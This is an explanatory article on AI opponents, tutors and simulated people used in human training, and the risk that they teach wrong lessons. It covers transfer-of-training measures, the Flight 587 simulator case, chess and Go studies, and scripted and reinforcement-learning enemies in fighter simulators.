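# AI opponents, teammates, simulated patients and tutors in human training, and the risk of teaching wrong lessons

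## How practice carries over to the real task, and how it can do harm

An AI training partner is a computer program that a person practises with to get better at another task, usually one that involves real people or real danger. Fighter pilots fly against software-controlled enemies, student counsellors interview patients played by a language model, and trainee surgeons operate on a simulated brain while a program follows their instruments and corrects them. These programs are useful because human opponents, actors and teachers cost money and are not always free, and some situations worth practising are too dangerous to stage. But the program may behave differently from the people or conditions the trainee will meet later, in which case the trainee may be learning to deal with the program instead.

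These programs fill four roles. An opponent tries to beat the trainee at chess, in an air battle or in a war game. The trainee wants to get better at beating people, so even a very strong opponent can be poor preparation if no person plays the way it does. A teammate does part of a joint job, such as flying the drone while the trainee works the camera. With a teammate, much of what the trainee has to learn is coordination: whom to tell what, and when.

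A simulated patient or pupil stands in for the person the trainee is learning to help. Medical schools have long hired standardised patients, people who learn to play a patient consistently for one student after another. A computer program can replace them, and it is cheaper and available at any hour. A tutor explains, prompts or corrects without taking part in the task. The trainee will usually have to work without the tutor later, so good performance during the lessons is little evidence by itself that the trainee can do the task alone.

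Developers build training partners in three main ways. The oldest is to write rules by hand, such as "if the trainee's aircraft comes within a certain distance, turn towards it". Such a partner does only what its programmers thought of, and a trainee who meets it often enough can learn the rules. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, such as a point for every win. The resulting program can be far stronger than anything written by hand, but it can also behave oddly, because it is rewarded for winning and not for playing like a human. The third is to instruct a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, to play a depressed patient or a confused pupil. The model can keep up almost any conversation, but nothing guarantees that a real patient or pupil would have given the same replies.

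### Measuring transfer

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another, usually the real task. It is positive when the practice helps, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it leaves a person worse at the real task than they would have been without it. A trainee who learns less from a simulator than they would have from a good instructor has still had positive transfer if the simulator made them better at the real task.

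Putting a number on transfer takes two groups of learners. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a practical guide for the US Air Force, describes the usual design. A control group learns the task in the aircraft only. A second group trains in a simulator first. The researcher then counts the hours that each group needs in the aircraft to reach the same standard. Let C be the control group's average, E the average of the simulator-trained group, and X the hours that this second group spent in the simulator. Then:

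percent transfer = (C − E) / C × 100

transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) / X

Percent transfer is the percentage of real flying time that simulator training saves. It does not account for the time trainees spend in the simulator, so the transfer effectiveness ratio measures the flying hours saved per simulator hour. In Payne's illustration, a control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft, while a group that first trains for 5 hours in the simulator needs 5. Percent transfer is 50% and the ratio is 1.0.

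Now suppose that the simulator-trained group needs 12 hours in the aircraft. With C = 10, E = 12 and X = 5, percent transfer is (10 − 12)/10 × 100 = −20%, and the ratio is (10 − 12)/5 = −0.4. These trainees gave up five hours to the simulator and then needed two hours more in the air than people who had never used it. Each simulator hour cost them another 24 minutes of flying. (Where the measure is a grade, so that higher is better, the numerator turns round and becomes E − C.)

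Both figures are averages over a whole task, so they can hide harm in one part of it. If a simulator saves three hours on landings but adds one hour on recovering from a spin, the total still shows two hours saved, and someone who looks only at the total will see no reason to stop teaching spins on it. The formulas also suit only tasks that people can repeat in reality until they reach a standard, which excludes handling a real emergency in flight.

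Researchers have rarely looked for negative transfer. Payne's guide assumes that a carefully planned study will concern a positive effect, and advises on how to get an estimate as close as possible to the largest the study could have shown. Four decades later, Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found only about a dozen recent studies that dealt specifically with negative transfer, most of them laboratory work with little bearing on professional training, so they interviewed ten training experts, eight from aviation and one each from medicine and shipping. All ten agreed that their fields do not commonly measure the effects of training, partly because regulations prescribe so much of it.

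The earlier research that Pennings and colleagues review suggests that practice is most likely to do harm when two tasks look alike but differ in their underlying rules, goals or controls. Because the tasks look alike, the trainee uses the familiar method, which is wrong for the new task. Training with a program that passes for a person fits this description fairly well.

### Three kinds of wrong lesson

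Negative transfer is judged by overall performance, so the term is too narrow to cover trainees who learn something useless or dangerous but still improve overall. A wrong lesson is anything learned from a training partner that does not help with the real task, whether or not overall performance falls. The experts whom Pennings and colleagues interviewed gave an example of each of the three main kinds. Their accounts are good evidence of how training can go wrong but poor evidence of how often it does, because the experts were recalling events, sometimes from years back, and the researchers had picked them from their own professional network.

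One kind is a harmful habit, a response that practice has made automatic but that is wrong in a real situation. Airline pilots repeatedly practise aborting take-off within a second if an engine fails while the aircraft is still slow enough to stop. According to one expert, 90% of pilots also abort when a tyre bursts. He explained that this is the wrong response because the burst leaves the aircraft with about half its braking power, so it will run off the end of the runway.

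Trainees can also fail to practise a skill because the training setting makes it unnecessary. The medical expert described a drug that is very hard to dissolve, so that preparing a dose takes about 15 ampoules and several people. Trainees had practised with plain salt solution, which one person can prepare alone, so they had never had to organise help. When a real emergency came, one person could not prepare the drug alone. The expert thought it better to leave the procedure out of training than to teach it that way.

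A tutor can leave the same sort of gap. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, warn that a trainee who gets continuous step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without gaining lasting knowledge of the anatomy, the sequence of steps or what to do when something fails. They consider this hazard plausible but say that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery. They propose testing whether performance holds up once the guidance is removed.

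The remaining kind is a trick that works only on the practice partner. One pilot learned in a simulator to rescue a badly timed landing in a heavy Boeing 737 by keeping the engine power on until touchdown, and it worked every time. He later found out that if the real aircraft bounces with the power above a certain limit, it retracts the spoilers, the panels that hold it down on the runway, and starts to fly again. With an AI opponent, the equivalent is a manoeuvre that exploits a quirk in the program.

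A trick raises the trainee's scores, so anyone who measures progress only against the training partner will mistake it for learning. A missing skill doesn't show up in the course records because no exercise tested it. A harmful habit may even earn the trainee praise for speed and consistency.

### American Airlines Flight 587

When trainers discuss negative transfer, the accident they cite most readily is the crash of American Airlines Flight 587, which involved no AI. On 12 November 2001 the Airbus A300-600 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747. Less than a minute and a half after lift-off, it ran into the 747's wake for the second time. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals to their limits five times in about seven seconds, alternating right and left. The tail fin broke off, and all 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

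The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, spent nearly three years on the case. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), concludes that the fin was not to blame, because it broke only under about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service. The pedal movements produced that load, not the wake, and the aircraft would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped at any moment before the fin broke. This left the question of why an experienced pilot had moved the pedals that way.

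From 1996, American Airlines developed a course to teach its pilots to recover from upsets, in which an aircraft rolls or pitches far outside its normal range. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told the pilot that he was taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual warning about its wake. The instructor then pressed a button, and the simulated A300 rolled about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other. To make sure the roll went that far, the airline had programmed the simulator so that the rudder and the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft had no effect until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds, while momentum kept the aircraft rolling. Pilots did not know that the simulator had been programmed this way, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

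A pilot who trusted the exercise would conclude that a wake can roll an A300 onto its side. In pilots' reports of real encounters by aircraft of that size, the bank was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. The pilot would also conclude that the controls do little at first, so they should be applied fully and held until the aircraft responds. Most importantly, the exercise didn't let pilots experience what full rudder really does at 240 knots.

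Investigators later had six pilots fly the exercise with four prescribed techniques, from partial use of the wheel and no rudder up to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank came out between 104 and 107 degrees whichever they used. Repetition could hardly teach anyone the right response when the four responses all ended in much the same place. (On an earlier run, which took most of the pilots by surprise, three of the six did stop the roll short of 90 degrees.)

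The first officer had been through this simulator training four times. On the actual flight, the controls worked at once, and the aircraft lurched to the right. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, he probably didn't realize that he had caused the lurch. He was expecting the wake to move the aircraft violently, and a small roll one way followed by a large one the other way was exactly what he had seen in the simulator. So he pushed the opposite pedal, and the next lurch reinforced his mistaken belief that the wake was responsible.

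The training's share of the blame is less clear than retellings of the case suggest. The board said the probable cause was the loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed two contributing factors, first the design of the A300-600's rudder controls, which were unusually light and grew more sensitive with speed, and then elements of the training course. It gave neither a percentage, and found only that the exercise "could have caused" him to form an exaggerated idea of wakes. The staff's draft had put the training first, but a majority of the board reversed the order, over the objections of two of the five members. One of them, Carol Carmody, wrote that the staff had found no unusual use of the rudder by this pilot before the course, known as AAMP, and that the rudder system had given no trouble in some 16 million hours "until the AAMP trained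 pilot flew it".

Some evidence points away from the simulator as the cause. The board judged that the first officer tended to overreact to wakes in general. A captain who flew with him in 1997 had seen him respond to a mild wake with rapid full pedal movements, and when the captain questioned him, he insisted that the course had taught him to. But he had attended the classroom part in March of that year and did not train in the simulator until November, so he may have meant the classroom. There the instructors presented the rudder as the most effective way to control roll when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, though the airline's own video urged small, smooth movements. American also gave the course to its pilots generally, and only one flight ended like this. Without a comparable group of untrained pilots, the case cannot establish negative transfer in the strict sense, but it gives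 an unusually complete account of how a simulator could cause it.

In 1997 a senior technical manager at American Airlines had already warned in a memorandum that the simulators did not behave like the aircraft and were "very likely" to give pilots a false sense of confidence. In a joint letter, Boeing, Airbus and the federal regulator called the course "excellent" but wrote that it put too much emphasis on the rudder. The airline, however, had flown and evaluated each rolling exercise in each type of simulator and had kept the manoeuvres within the range of valid aerodynamic data.

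Two terms help to sort out what went wrong there. Validation is checking that a simulation is accurate enough for its stated use. Face validity is the judgement of experts that something looks right, without a test of its effects. The exercise had at least some face validity, and for its stated use, practice in getting upright from an extreme bank, it may have been accurate enough. Nobody had validated it as a lesson about wakes, and it was teaching one. (Stricter methods of validation exist, and Dutch researchers have tried them on simulated fighter opponents.)

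### The dispute over fidelity

The NTSB concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple computer screens, might be more suitable for this sort of training than advanced simulators, because they carried less risk of introducing incorrect information. By contrast, according to *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations*, designers of training devices traditionally tried to duplicate the real setting as closely as they could, believing that greater realism made for better training.

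Fidelity, the technical word for realism, is how closely a simulation matches what it represents in looks, function or behaviour. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* separates four types. Physical fidelity concerns appearance, such as whether a simulated ship's bridge looks like a real one. Functional fidelity concerns whether the equipment works as the real equipment does. Perceptual fidelity, also called psychological fidelity, concerns how the trainee perceives the experience. Behavioural fidelity applies to simulated people and concerns how closely they act and react as real ones would. The simulator that trained the first officer of Flight 587 reproduced an airliner's controls but lacked functional fidelity, because moving the controls did not have the effect it would have had in flight.

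The traditional belief still has support. *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments*, a study of sound in flight simulators, cites evidence that new skills carry over to reality only if the simulation is sufficiently realistic. Several experts interviewed by Pennings and colleagues said much the same. Two of them advised against training airline pilots in small aircraft, because habits learned in a light aircraft may carry over badly to a heavy one.

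The best-known evidence that more realistic simulators don't necessarily teach better comes from medicine. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) collected 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with cheap, crude ones. The skills were listening to hearts and lungs, surgical techniques, and managing complex emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Trainees in both conditions did better than people with no such training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic device, and the average differences ran from 1% to 2%. *Simulation-based education in urology* notes that a very lifelike set-up may even overload beginners learning one simple step.

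In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) concluded that medical educators should stop using the word "fidelity". They proposed replacing it with two terms, "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and wanted designers to focus on the second, which is the match between what the trainee must do in the simulator and what the real task requires. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives an example from earlier work, in which instructors use chicken breast to teach doctors to guide a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. The chicken breast looks nothing like a patient, but it behaves enough like one under the ultrasound probe, which is where the trainee is looking.

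On this view, the two camps disagree less than they appear to. The crude simulators in Norman's review probably did well because they kept the features the skill depended on and dropped the rest. Leaving out a feature is different from misrepresenting one. Practising on a chicken breast doesn't mislead trainees about the parts of a patient it lacks. But if it gave a misleading picture on the screen, they would learn to aim the needle wrongly, even if the skin were lifelike. The A300 exercise was false in the same way, because it misrepresented how the aircraft responds to the pilot's actions.

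When a simulation represents a person, the person's behaviour is what needs to be realistic. A counsellor learns when to press and when to wait from the way a patient answers. A text-only patient could teach this if its answers were realistic, but one with a perfect face and voice who opened up after any question would teach the counsellor that any question will do. Similarly, a simulated enemy pilot who always breaks left would teach trainees to expect that from real opponents. The medical reviews offer little direct evidence on this, since most of the skills they covered involve examining or repairing the patient's body rather than talking with the patient. The argument for behavioural fidelity therefore rests, so far, on analogy with physical skills such as handling a needle or a rudder.

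A simulated person need not be complete in every respect. A beginner may be better off with a patient who is simpler than any real one, just as a lifelike operating theatre can be too much on the first day. The reactions that matter are those the trainee will come to rely on. In *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments in Experimentation*, Harris, Bird and colleagues (2020) complain that evaluations of virtual reality too often confuse presentation with function. They want developers to establish, before anyone trains on a simulation, that it captures the fundamental features of the real task and that people behave in it as they do in reality. Testing the second requirement means looking at what trainees do. Had American Airlines compared its pilots' rudder movements in the simulator with those that a real wake calls for, it could have seen the difference.

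## Chess players who trained against computers

Chess players were the first large group of people to practise against AI. The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977, and by 1987 about one and a half million West Germans owned a chess computer. Chess is also unusually well suited to research on transfer, meaning whether players can use what they learned from a machine when they play without it, because tournaments record every move and ban players from using computers during games.

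In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found from these records that practice against a computer made people better at beating other people. They also found that players with access to computers gained less from their opponents' blunders, probably because the machines did not blunder as people do.

### Western Europe and the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union offered a comparison group for studying how chess computers affected Western players. It had plenty of strong players but practically no chess computers, because no Soviet firm made a competitive one and a Western embargo on electronics kept out foreign ones. Imports began to reach Soviet players only around 1989, as the Iron Curtain fell. Comparing Western players only with themselves, before and after 1977, would not work because they might have been improving anyway. Comparing players who bought a chess computer with players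 who didn't would also be misleading, because the keenest players are the most likely to buy one.

This history allowed a method called difference-in-differences. Let W₁ and W₂ be the average rating of Western players before and after 1977, and S₁ and S₂ the Soviet averages in the same two periods. Then:

effect of access = (W₂ − W₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

If Western players gained 30 points and Soviet players gained 19, the estimate would be 11. Looking at changes within each region removes lasting differences between the regions, such as a stronger tradition of coaching. Subtracting the Soviet change removes whatever happened to everyone, such as advances in chess theory. What remains is the effect of the computers, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. (The study itself runs a regression that compares each player with his or her own record in other years and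 also allows for age.)

Nobody can prove that this condition holds, but the dates allow a check. The two regions' ratings should move together before 1977, draw apart while only Western players had computers, and come back together after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka found this pattern.

*How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance*, a summary for managers, puts the sample at more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, played from 1970 to 2000. The working paper on the same study, which contains the detailed results, gives larger numbers in its introduction, more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million games, but its data section agrees with the smaller ones.

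### Eleven Elo points

An Elo rating sums up a player's results against other rated players. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. A novice has about 800 points and the world champion close to 2,900. If one player's rating is Δ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

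E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average. Against a former equal, a player with access could expect a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 0.516 per game, or 51.6 points from 100 games instead of 50. The gain is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer. The regression compares ratings, not yearly changes in them, so the 11 points are a difference in level. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers that treats the chess study as its closest precedent, instead describes the effect as roughly 11 points a year.

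Ratings show only how players stand relative to one another, so the study also measured the quality of the moves themselves. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, evaluates the position that the best available move would have led to and the position that the player's actual move led to. The difference is the centipawn loss:

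centipawn loss = evaluation after the best move − evaluation after the move played

A player who could have been 0.8 pawns ahead but ends up 0.3 ahead has lost 50 centipawns. Gaessler and Piezunka calculated this loss for some 21 million moves, excluding the opening, and averaged it for each player and year. Players with access to chess computers lost 0.36 fewer centipawns per move, but the standard error was 0.30, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

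That result is awkward, because a technical appendix to the working paper argues that Elo "is not suitable for our analysis" and that centipawn loss is better for comparing players across decades and countries. The main text defends the ratings because Soviet and Western players met often in international tournaments. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found that a given rating in classical chess after the Covid pandemic was equivalent to a higher one before it, which means that players had improved without their ratings showing it. In the chess computer study, though, this flaw would tend to hide a benefit, because Western players' ratings would barely move if they mostly played one another and all improved together. The results of games between the two regions, a third measure, support the ratings. In those games, access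 to chess computers raised the chance of winning by an estimated 6 percentage points.

Most of the gain went to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. In the late 1970s such a machine played like an amateur at best, while the machines of the 1990s reached grandmaster strength. Gaessler and Piezunka explain that a player learns little from an opponent whose replies are easy to foresee. As a check, they reran the analysis as if each year's machines were 250 or 500 points stronger than they were, and the effect shrank and often vanished. One weakness is that the analysis uses a player's rating that year both to determine whether a machine outranked the player and as the outcome to be explained. But ratings among Western players active throughout the 1980s also spread out only about half as much as among their Soviet counterparts, as one would expect if the weaker Western players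 were catching up.

Computers seem to have made less difference to the top players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no clear jump when stronger programs arrived. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet were both spreading.

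Players with few human partners also gained more. The study had no record of who practised with whom, so it used the number of chess events in a country relative to the number of players as a proxy for the availability of partners. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, the benefit of access was about a quarter smaller. Players with access to suitably strong machines entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

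### Opponents' blunders

Gaessler and Piezunka studied blunders in the games between Western and Soviet players. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the 90th percentile, roughly the worst tenth of moves. They asked how much an opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning, and whether the increase was the same for players with and without access to chess computers. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, relative to a player without access whose opponent did not blunder.

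| | Opponent did not blunder | Opponent blundered |
|---|---|---|
| No access to chess computers | 0 (baseline) | +32.4 |
| Access to chess computers | +7.7 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder was worth 32.4 points to a player without access to chess computers and 29.6 to a player with it. The difference of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1.3, so it is just statistically significant at the usual level, and Gaessler and Piezunka report that it held up under other definitions of a blunder. Players with access still won more often than the others, even after a blunder, so this is not negative transfer. If there was a wrong lesson, it was a missing skill in exploiting blunders.

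The proposed reason is that machines, unlike human partners, don't blunder because they are tired, distracted or forgetful, so someone who practises mostly against machines gets less practice at exploiting such mistakes. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who grew up in Russia without chess computers, envied today's players their electronic sparring partners partly because "they never get tired". On this account, that same quality makes machines slightly misleading substitutes for human opponents.

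The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, since it did not examine the moves that chess computers of the period made. The early computers played no better than amateurs, so they must have made plenty of bad moves, many of which would count as blunders under Stockfish's evaluation. If the machines did leave a gap in people's training, it was probably because they made different kinds of mistakes than people do, not because they made none.

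Computers may also not have caused the differences. The study records whether players lived in a region where chess computers were on sale, not whether they used one. A 1987 market survey suggests that about one in six West German chess players owned a chess computer, though most players were casual and serious players may have been more likely to buy one. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that counting non-users as users most likely makes the effect look smaller than it was. That is right if computers were the only difference between the regions.

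Early chess computers always opened the same way when they played White, the side that moves first, so people usually took White themselves. If training against computers caused the improvement, it should be larger in the games people played as White. The average loss did fall further in those games, by 0.71 centipawns compared with 0.38 for Black. But the difference was not significant (p between 0.1 and 0.2), so it adds little evidence that computers were the cause.

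The opening of the Soviet Union gave its players computers, but it also brought easier travel, new opponents and economic upheaval, and the timing of the change in ratings cannot separate these effects. This is less of a problem for the finding on weaker players, which holds when the regression allows for anything that affected a whole region in a given year. The finding on blunders has no such control. From 1977 until around 1989, every player with computer access in these games faced a Soviet opponent, and every player without it faced a Western one. If Soviet players were better at holding on after a mistake, the table would look much the same. It could also look that way because players who already win more games without an opponent's blunder have less to gain from one.

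There is fairly good evidence that chess computers helped people play against other people. The evidence that they left a gap is suggestive, because it rests on one modest statistical result that nobody appears to have replicated in another game or period.

### Professional Go players

Chess computers of the 1980s were too weak to teach the best players much. In Go, a board game about surrounding territory, professionals went very quickly from having no useful computer opponent to one they could not beat. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In February 2017, an update to the Go program Leela gave the public a program stronger than any professional.

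Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, analysed 749,190 moves from 24,973 professional Go games played between 2015 and 2019. For each of the first 30 moves in a game, they calculated how much lower the player's probability of winning was than if the player had chosen the move the program Leela rated best. The average shortfall was 2.47 percentage points per move before Leela's release and dropped by about 0.76 points, or 30%, afterwards. Players under 27 improved by a further 0.2 to 0.27 points. Unlike in the chess study, players at every level benefited, though the less skilled still gained most.

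These professionals used the programs more as tutors than as opponents. The programs show several good moves with the probability of winning after each, and a player can try a move and see the best reply. How people use such feedback seems to matter. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 members of an online chess platform and found that AI feedback on failures raised later performance, while feedback on successes lowered it. Members were far more likely to ask for feedback on their successes than on their failures.

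The Go study has no comparison group like the Soviet Union, because every professional could get the program at about the same time. Choi and colleagues had no data on who used it, so they compared younger players with older ones, assuming that younger players used it more. Their measure also favours imitation, because the moves were graded by Leela Zero, a program that professionals had been studying. A player who memorised its openings would score as a better decision-maker, and players did choose its first suggestion more often after 2017. The better openings also led to more wins, so this is hardly a wrong lesson, but it may be narrower than a general improvement in judgement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* covers a longer period, using 5.8 million professional decisions from 1950 to 2021. It also finds better play after AlphaGo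 and links part of the improvement to more novel moves. Neither study tested whether professionals had become worse at exploiting a human opponent's mistakes.

### Engines that play like people

Gaessler and Piezunka advise combining AI training with practice against humans. They also suggest that a program might train people better if it sometimes blundered as a person would. It is easy to weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, as chess websites have long done, but harder to make its mistakes resemble a person's.

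McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different search limit, on positions from online games and counted how often each version chose the move the human had played. The strongest versions did best for players of almost every level, although they play far better than those players. The weak versions were not especially good at predicting weak players. A weakened engine makes mistakes that a trainee can exploit, but they are not the mistakes human opponents make, so its behavioural fidelity is low even when its strength is right.

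The same paper introduced Maia, an engine that learns to predict what a person would play instead of what would win. Its developers used the kind of neural network that powers AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, but trained it on human games from the website Lichess and removed the search through future moves. They trained nine versions, each on players in a different narrow rating band, covering ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each version was best at predicting players near its own band.

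Later versions imitate people more closely. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account, partly to represent improvement smoothly. In a random sample of positions, the predicted chance of finding the right move rose steadily with skill in 27% of cases for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original versions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original on the same test. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes another successor that adapts to an individual from about 20 games, so a player could in principle rehearse against an imitation of the next opponent. For Go, *Matilda* (2026) describes a network that imitates human players of a chosen strength and era.

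An engine that matches human moves at a high rate may still not blunder like a person. *ChessArena* (2025) puts the strength of the Maia version trained on 1100-rated players at about 1600, probably because the engine plays the move most people at that level would choose. Individual lapses differ from one person to the next, so they tend to drop out of the imitation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly argues that move-matching accuracy fails to capture how much human decisions vary. Maia-3's developers also removed moves made under time pressure from its training data because such moves are erratic. That is reasonable for prediction, but players short of time are especially likely to blunder. An engine could therefore be the best available predictor of human moves and still give little practice at punishing one-off mistakes.

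As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether training against human-like engines restores the skill that Gaessler and Piezunka found lacking. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned online players to different bots, but measured rematch requests rather than learning. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people played 600 games with different kinds of help. Players rated below 2000 won more often with advice that accounted for how a human would continue the game than with Stockfish's advice. This suggests that a model of human play can give better advice, but the players had the advice in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would play better later without it.

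The closest thing to a training trial is *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students who played against an engine set to their level. Students who received only automatic hints improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for the best move at any time improved by 30%. Both groups faced the same engine, so the trial cannot show whether they would have learned more from a more human-like opponent. A direct test would randomly assign players to a human-like engine or an ordinary engine of equal strength, then compare how often the two groups turned a human opponent's blunder into a win.

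## Computer-flown enemies in fighter pilot simulators

A simulated enemy pilot can differ from a real one in many more ways than a chess engine can differ from a human opponent. The chess engine plays on the same board and under the same rules as a person, but the simulation has to represent an aircraft, its radar and weapons, and a pilot who sees only part of the battle. Supplying human opponents is also a particular burden in fighter training, because experienced pilots may learn very little from the hours they spend playing the enemy.

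Militaries call software-controlled units computer-generated forces. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) reports that those used in pilot training behave predictably and generally lack realism, so instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand.

### How a scripted enemy works

Developers usually ask experienced pilots how they would act and turn the answers into rules, losing some of the expertise in the process. The rules are often written as a finite-state machine, in which the simulated pilot is in one state at a time, such as attacking or defending. Each state has its own way of flying, and fixed conditions determine when the program switches to another.

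DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe some simple enemies that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for a contest in dogfighting, which is combat at such close range that the pilots can see each other. The software works out a speed and heading from the positions of the two aircraft, then moves the simulated stick and throttle to hold them. If the opponent is more than 10 miles away and at an angle of less than 60 degrees, the rule is to fly straight at it at full speed. If an opponent closes in from behind, a script can slow the aircraft sharply so that the opponent flies past. Add one more rule for illustration, to turn towards any opponent nearby, and a fight could run like this:

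1. The two aircraft start 12 miles apart, almost nose to nose. The first rule applies, so the enemy flies straight at the trainee at full speed.
2. They pass each other. The trainee is now nearby, so the enemy turns towards the trainee.
3. The trainee turns more tightly, gets behind the enemy and closes in fast. This meets the condition for defending, and the enemy slows sharply.
4. The trainee can't slow down in time and flies past. Nobody is behind the enemy any more, so the program switches back to attacking, with the trainee directly in front of its guns.

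A behaviour tree arranges the same kind of rules into branches. In an example from Gorton and colleagues, one aircraft intercepts another by coming round behind it. Two branches match the target's speed and altitude while a third steers through a series of sub-goals. The program runs through the tree at every time step. Some nodes carry out their steps in order until one fails, and others try alternatives until one succeeds. Every branch returns one of the same three results (success, failure or still running), so a developer can insert a new branch anywhere. This makes a large tree easier to extend than a large state machine.

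### Beating the script

The braking trick in the example works once. On the next attempt, a trainee who remembers it can hang back, wait for the enemy to slow down and shoot at an easy target. This is gaming, which means learning to beat the script instead of a pilot. The trainee has learned to control the closing speed, which is useful, but has also learned to expect every enemy to brake. A human opponent who had lost that way once would probably try something else.

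Aptima, a contractor, led research on this problem for the US Air Force. Its account, *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, describes how trainees game the script as they become proficient, by learning to counter its predictable moves. Novices can make mistakes so large that the script has no response to them.

Scripted enemies also respond poorly to subtle or original moves. If a trainee pretends to retreat to draw the enemy into a trap, a person might pursue, suspect the trap or hesitate. A script that measures only distance and angle will respond only to those, so the trainee doesn't learn whether the bluff was good. A bad move can also go unpunished, and the trainee may conclude that it works. Human operators often take over from the software at such moments, which makes training more expensive and limits it to times when an operator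 is available.

Even a tactically sound response from a computer-flown enemy can spoil the lesson. *Requirements for Future SAFs* (Wray, Priest and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in which a trainee must intercept two groups of enemy aircraft at long range, one after the other. The trainee makes a defensive turn during the first intercept and falls behind schedule. The second group keeps coming, as competent pilots would, and the trainee may lose the chance to practise two separate intercepts. An operator can preserve that chance by turning the second group away for a while, even though no sensible enemy would do this.

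### Opponents that learn

Reinforcement learning does away with the written rules. Many times a second, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. Training adjusts the program so that its choices earn the largest expected total:

expected total = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

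Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain in detail how a team at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin built such an opponent. The state included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, as well as how much damage each had taken. The actions were settings of the throttle and of the three main control surfaces, which the program could change 50 times per simulated second. The contest's own reward came from damage to the opponent. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, between 500 and 3,000, the rate was:

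damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. A beginner flying at random would hardly ever earn anything this way, so it would have nothing to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for things that lead to a good shot, a technique called reward shaping.

These extra rewards strongly affected how the program fought. The team trained three separate policies, or ways of flying, and a fourth program that chose between them ten times a second. One policy was rewarded for getting behind the opponent, the position that fighter pilots learn to seek. The other two were rewarded for pointing the nose at the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, so they learned to attack from every side, including head on.

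The discount factor also favoured quick results. The three policies used γ = 0.99 at 50 steps a second, so a reward five seconds away was worth only 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, of an immediate one.

A learning program also needs opponents. In self-play, it fights earlier versions of itself, which can make it very skilled but gives it no practice against people. DeMay and colleagues describe a system that stored old versions and matched the newest one against them, choosing the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, the system saved a copy and continued training. Lockheed's program fought 30 other opponents as well as itself, and its flying policies took up to a month to reach their best performance.

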